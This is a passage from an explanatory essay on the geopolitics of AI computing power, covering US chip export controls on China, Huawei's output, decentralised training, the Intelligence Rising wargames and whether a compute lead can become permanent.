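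By then China itself had restricted imports of the H200 to make its technology companies buy Chinese processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval. An H200 has the same peak computing power as an H100, so this stock had about two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei was expected to produce in 2026. China's government was apparently willing to give up a lot of computing power now to depend less on American suppliers later.

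### The disagreement over the controls

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the controls work and should stay. It calculates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output relative to Nvidia's would fall from 4 percent to 2 percent. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese company Tencent, gave this view some support when he said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

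A second group supports the aim of export controls but doubts how well they work. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling had probably been large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

Others think the controls help China in the long run. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, argued that keeping American companies out of the Chinese market benefits their Chinese competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed.

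Huawei's revenue is growing by 60 percent a year and its chip production by almost 90 percent, but the world's new computing power is growing by about 150 percent. Huawei's share of the world's supply is therefore shrinking even as it gains customers in China. Huang's argument depends on whether Chinese companies eventually learn enough from these sales to grow faster than their foreign rivals.

The controls have also produced a much larger gap in hardware than in the quality of models. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China, but its models are only about seven months ahead on average. One explanation is that methods spread easily and a country needs only part of its chips to train a good model. Another is that Chinese developers have had better chips than the official figures suggest. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns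 in leading Chinese models consistent with training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If the second explanation is right, stricter enforcement could widen the gap in models.

### The leader's own dependence

The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan because the other countries in the supply chain cooperate, or at least comply. Without them, its lead in computing power would soon shrink, despite its large stock of chips. If foreign manufacturers could keep expanding production and sold every new chip outside the United States, the American share would fall from 72 percent to about 28 percent in a year. This is an extreme case, because the manufacturers would lose their biggest customers and they need American chip designs, but it shows that suppliers have power over the leader as well as its rivals.

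American policy reduces that dependence in two ways. The Pax Silica initiative coordinates the supply chains of the United States and its allies, and TSMC is investing $165 billion in factories in Arizona, the first of which is already producing chips. Both make the leading group harder to break up, but they also leave the leader with partners who could demand a share of the gains.

### Training spread over many sites

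An AI developer used to need one huge data centre to train a leading model, which made the project easy to find and shut down. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways of spreading the work. In distributed training, one organisation uses several of its own data centres. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their machines without anyone in overall control.

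Both work by giving each site its own copy of the model and part of the data. The sites train separately for a while, then combine what their copies have learned and continue from the result. Newer methods can reduce the communication this requires by a factor of up to 500, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. Machines on different continents trained a model called INTELLECT-1 while synchronising only once every 38 minutes.

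A party that others are trying to exclude could combine small groups of chips in several countries, so an attack on one site wouldn't end the project. It could also divide a large job among several cloud companies so that none of them noticed its full size. The American rule on linked data centres counts such sites together, but officials can enforce it only if they discover the links.

The total amount of computing power is a harder limit. Folding@home, a volunteer project for medical research, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. These were far less powerful than H100s, but even 280,000 H100s would amount to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power in May 2026. The models that volunteers have trained so far have about 10 billion parameters and do worse on tests than conventionally trained models of similar size.

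Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any useful new method themselves. Several already distribute training across multiple data centres, which helps them get around limits on the electricity available in any one place. Decentralised training mainly makes weaker parties harder to shut down.

### Force, theft and the Intelligence Rising games

Rivals who can't buy, build or rent enough chips may turn to sabotage or war. Most of the evidence on how this might happen comes from simulations. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Players play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, and compete to develop AI powerful enough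 to transform the world.

Power over AI was very unequally distributed in the games, partly because the most advanced models needed so much computing power. Players tried to accumulate chips, researchers and data. Usually no single player won the race outright, and several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which the facilitators call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Companies tended to line up with their own governments, so the final contest was between an American bloc and a Chinese one.

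The losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of model parameters or secret methods was among the most common events in all the games. Players also sometimes used force over Taiwan, but disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it.

These findings are the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, and its rules determine how easily a team can catch up or steal. They show how people reason when they think they are about to lose such a race, but not how likely any outcome is. Still, some players attacked because they feared being shut out, as Katzke and Futerman predict for real states.

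Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A war over Taiwan that disrupted chip supplies could therefore hurt China, the weaker side, more than the United States, although a desperate government might still prefer war to falling permanently behind.

### From a long lead to lock-in

The controls on China show that a leading state can keep a rival's computing power to a small fraction of its own for years. This lead is locked in only if the rival also cannot build its own supply.

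Suppose a rival produces a twenty-fifth as much computing power each year as the leader, roughly the position of Huawei relative to Nvidia. If the leader's annual output grows 2.5-fold a year and the rival's grows 3.5-fold, the rival catches up after nine and a half years. If both grow at the same rate, it never catches up. If the leader's output stops growing while the rival's grows 2.5-fold a year, the rival catches up in three and a half years.

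If the leader's chip production slowed, its existing stock would keep its value for longer, but a rival with its own factories could catch up more easily. The leader would be safe only if the rival's production slowed too, for example because both had reached the same physical limit before the rival caught up.

Trade restrictions weaken as the rival replaces foreign machines, memory and designs with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind until at least 2030, but a forecast of a few years can't show that China will never develop these technologies. To shut a rival out permanently, the leader would have to keep its partners from selling the missing parts, maintain the same policy through every change of government, and stop the rival from inventing substitutes on its own territory. Stopping the rival from inventing substitutes would probably require the power to inspect or destroy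 its factories, and an advantage in chips doesn't give the leader that power over a state with nuclear weapons.
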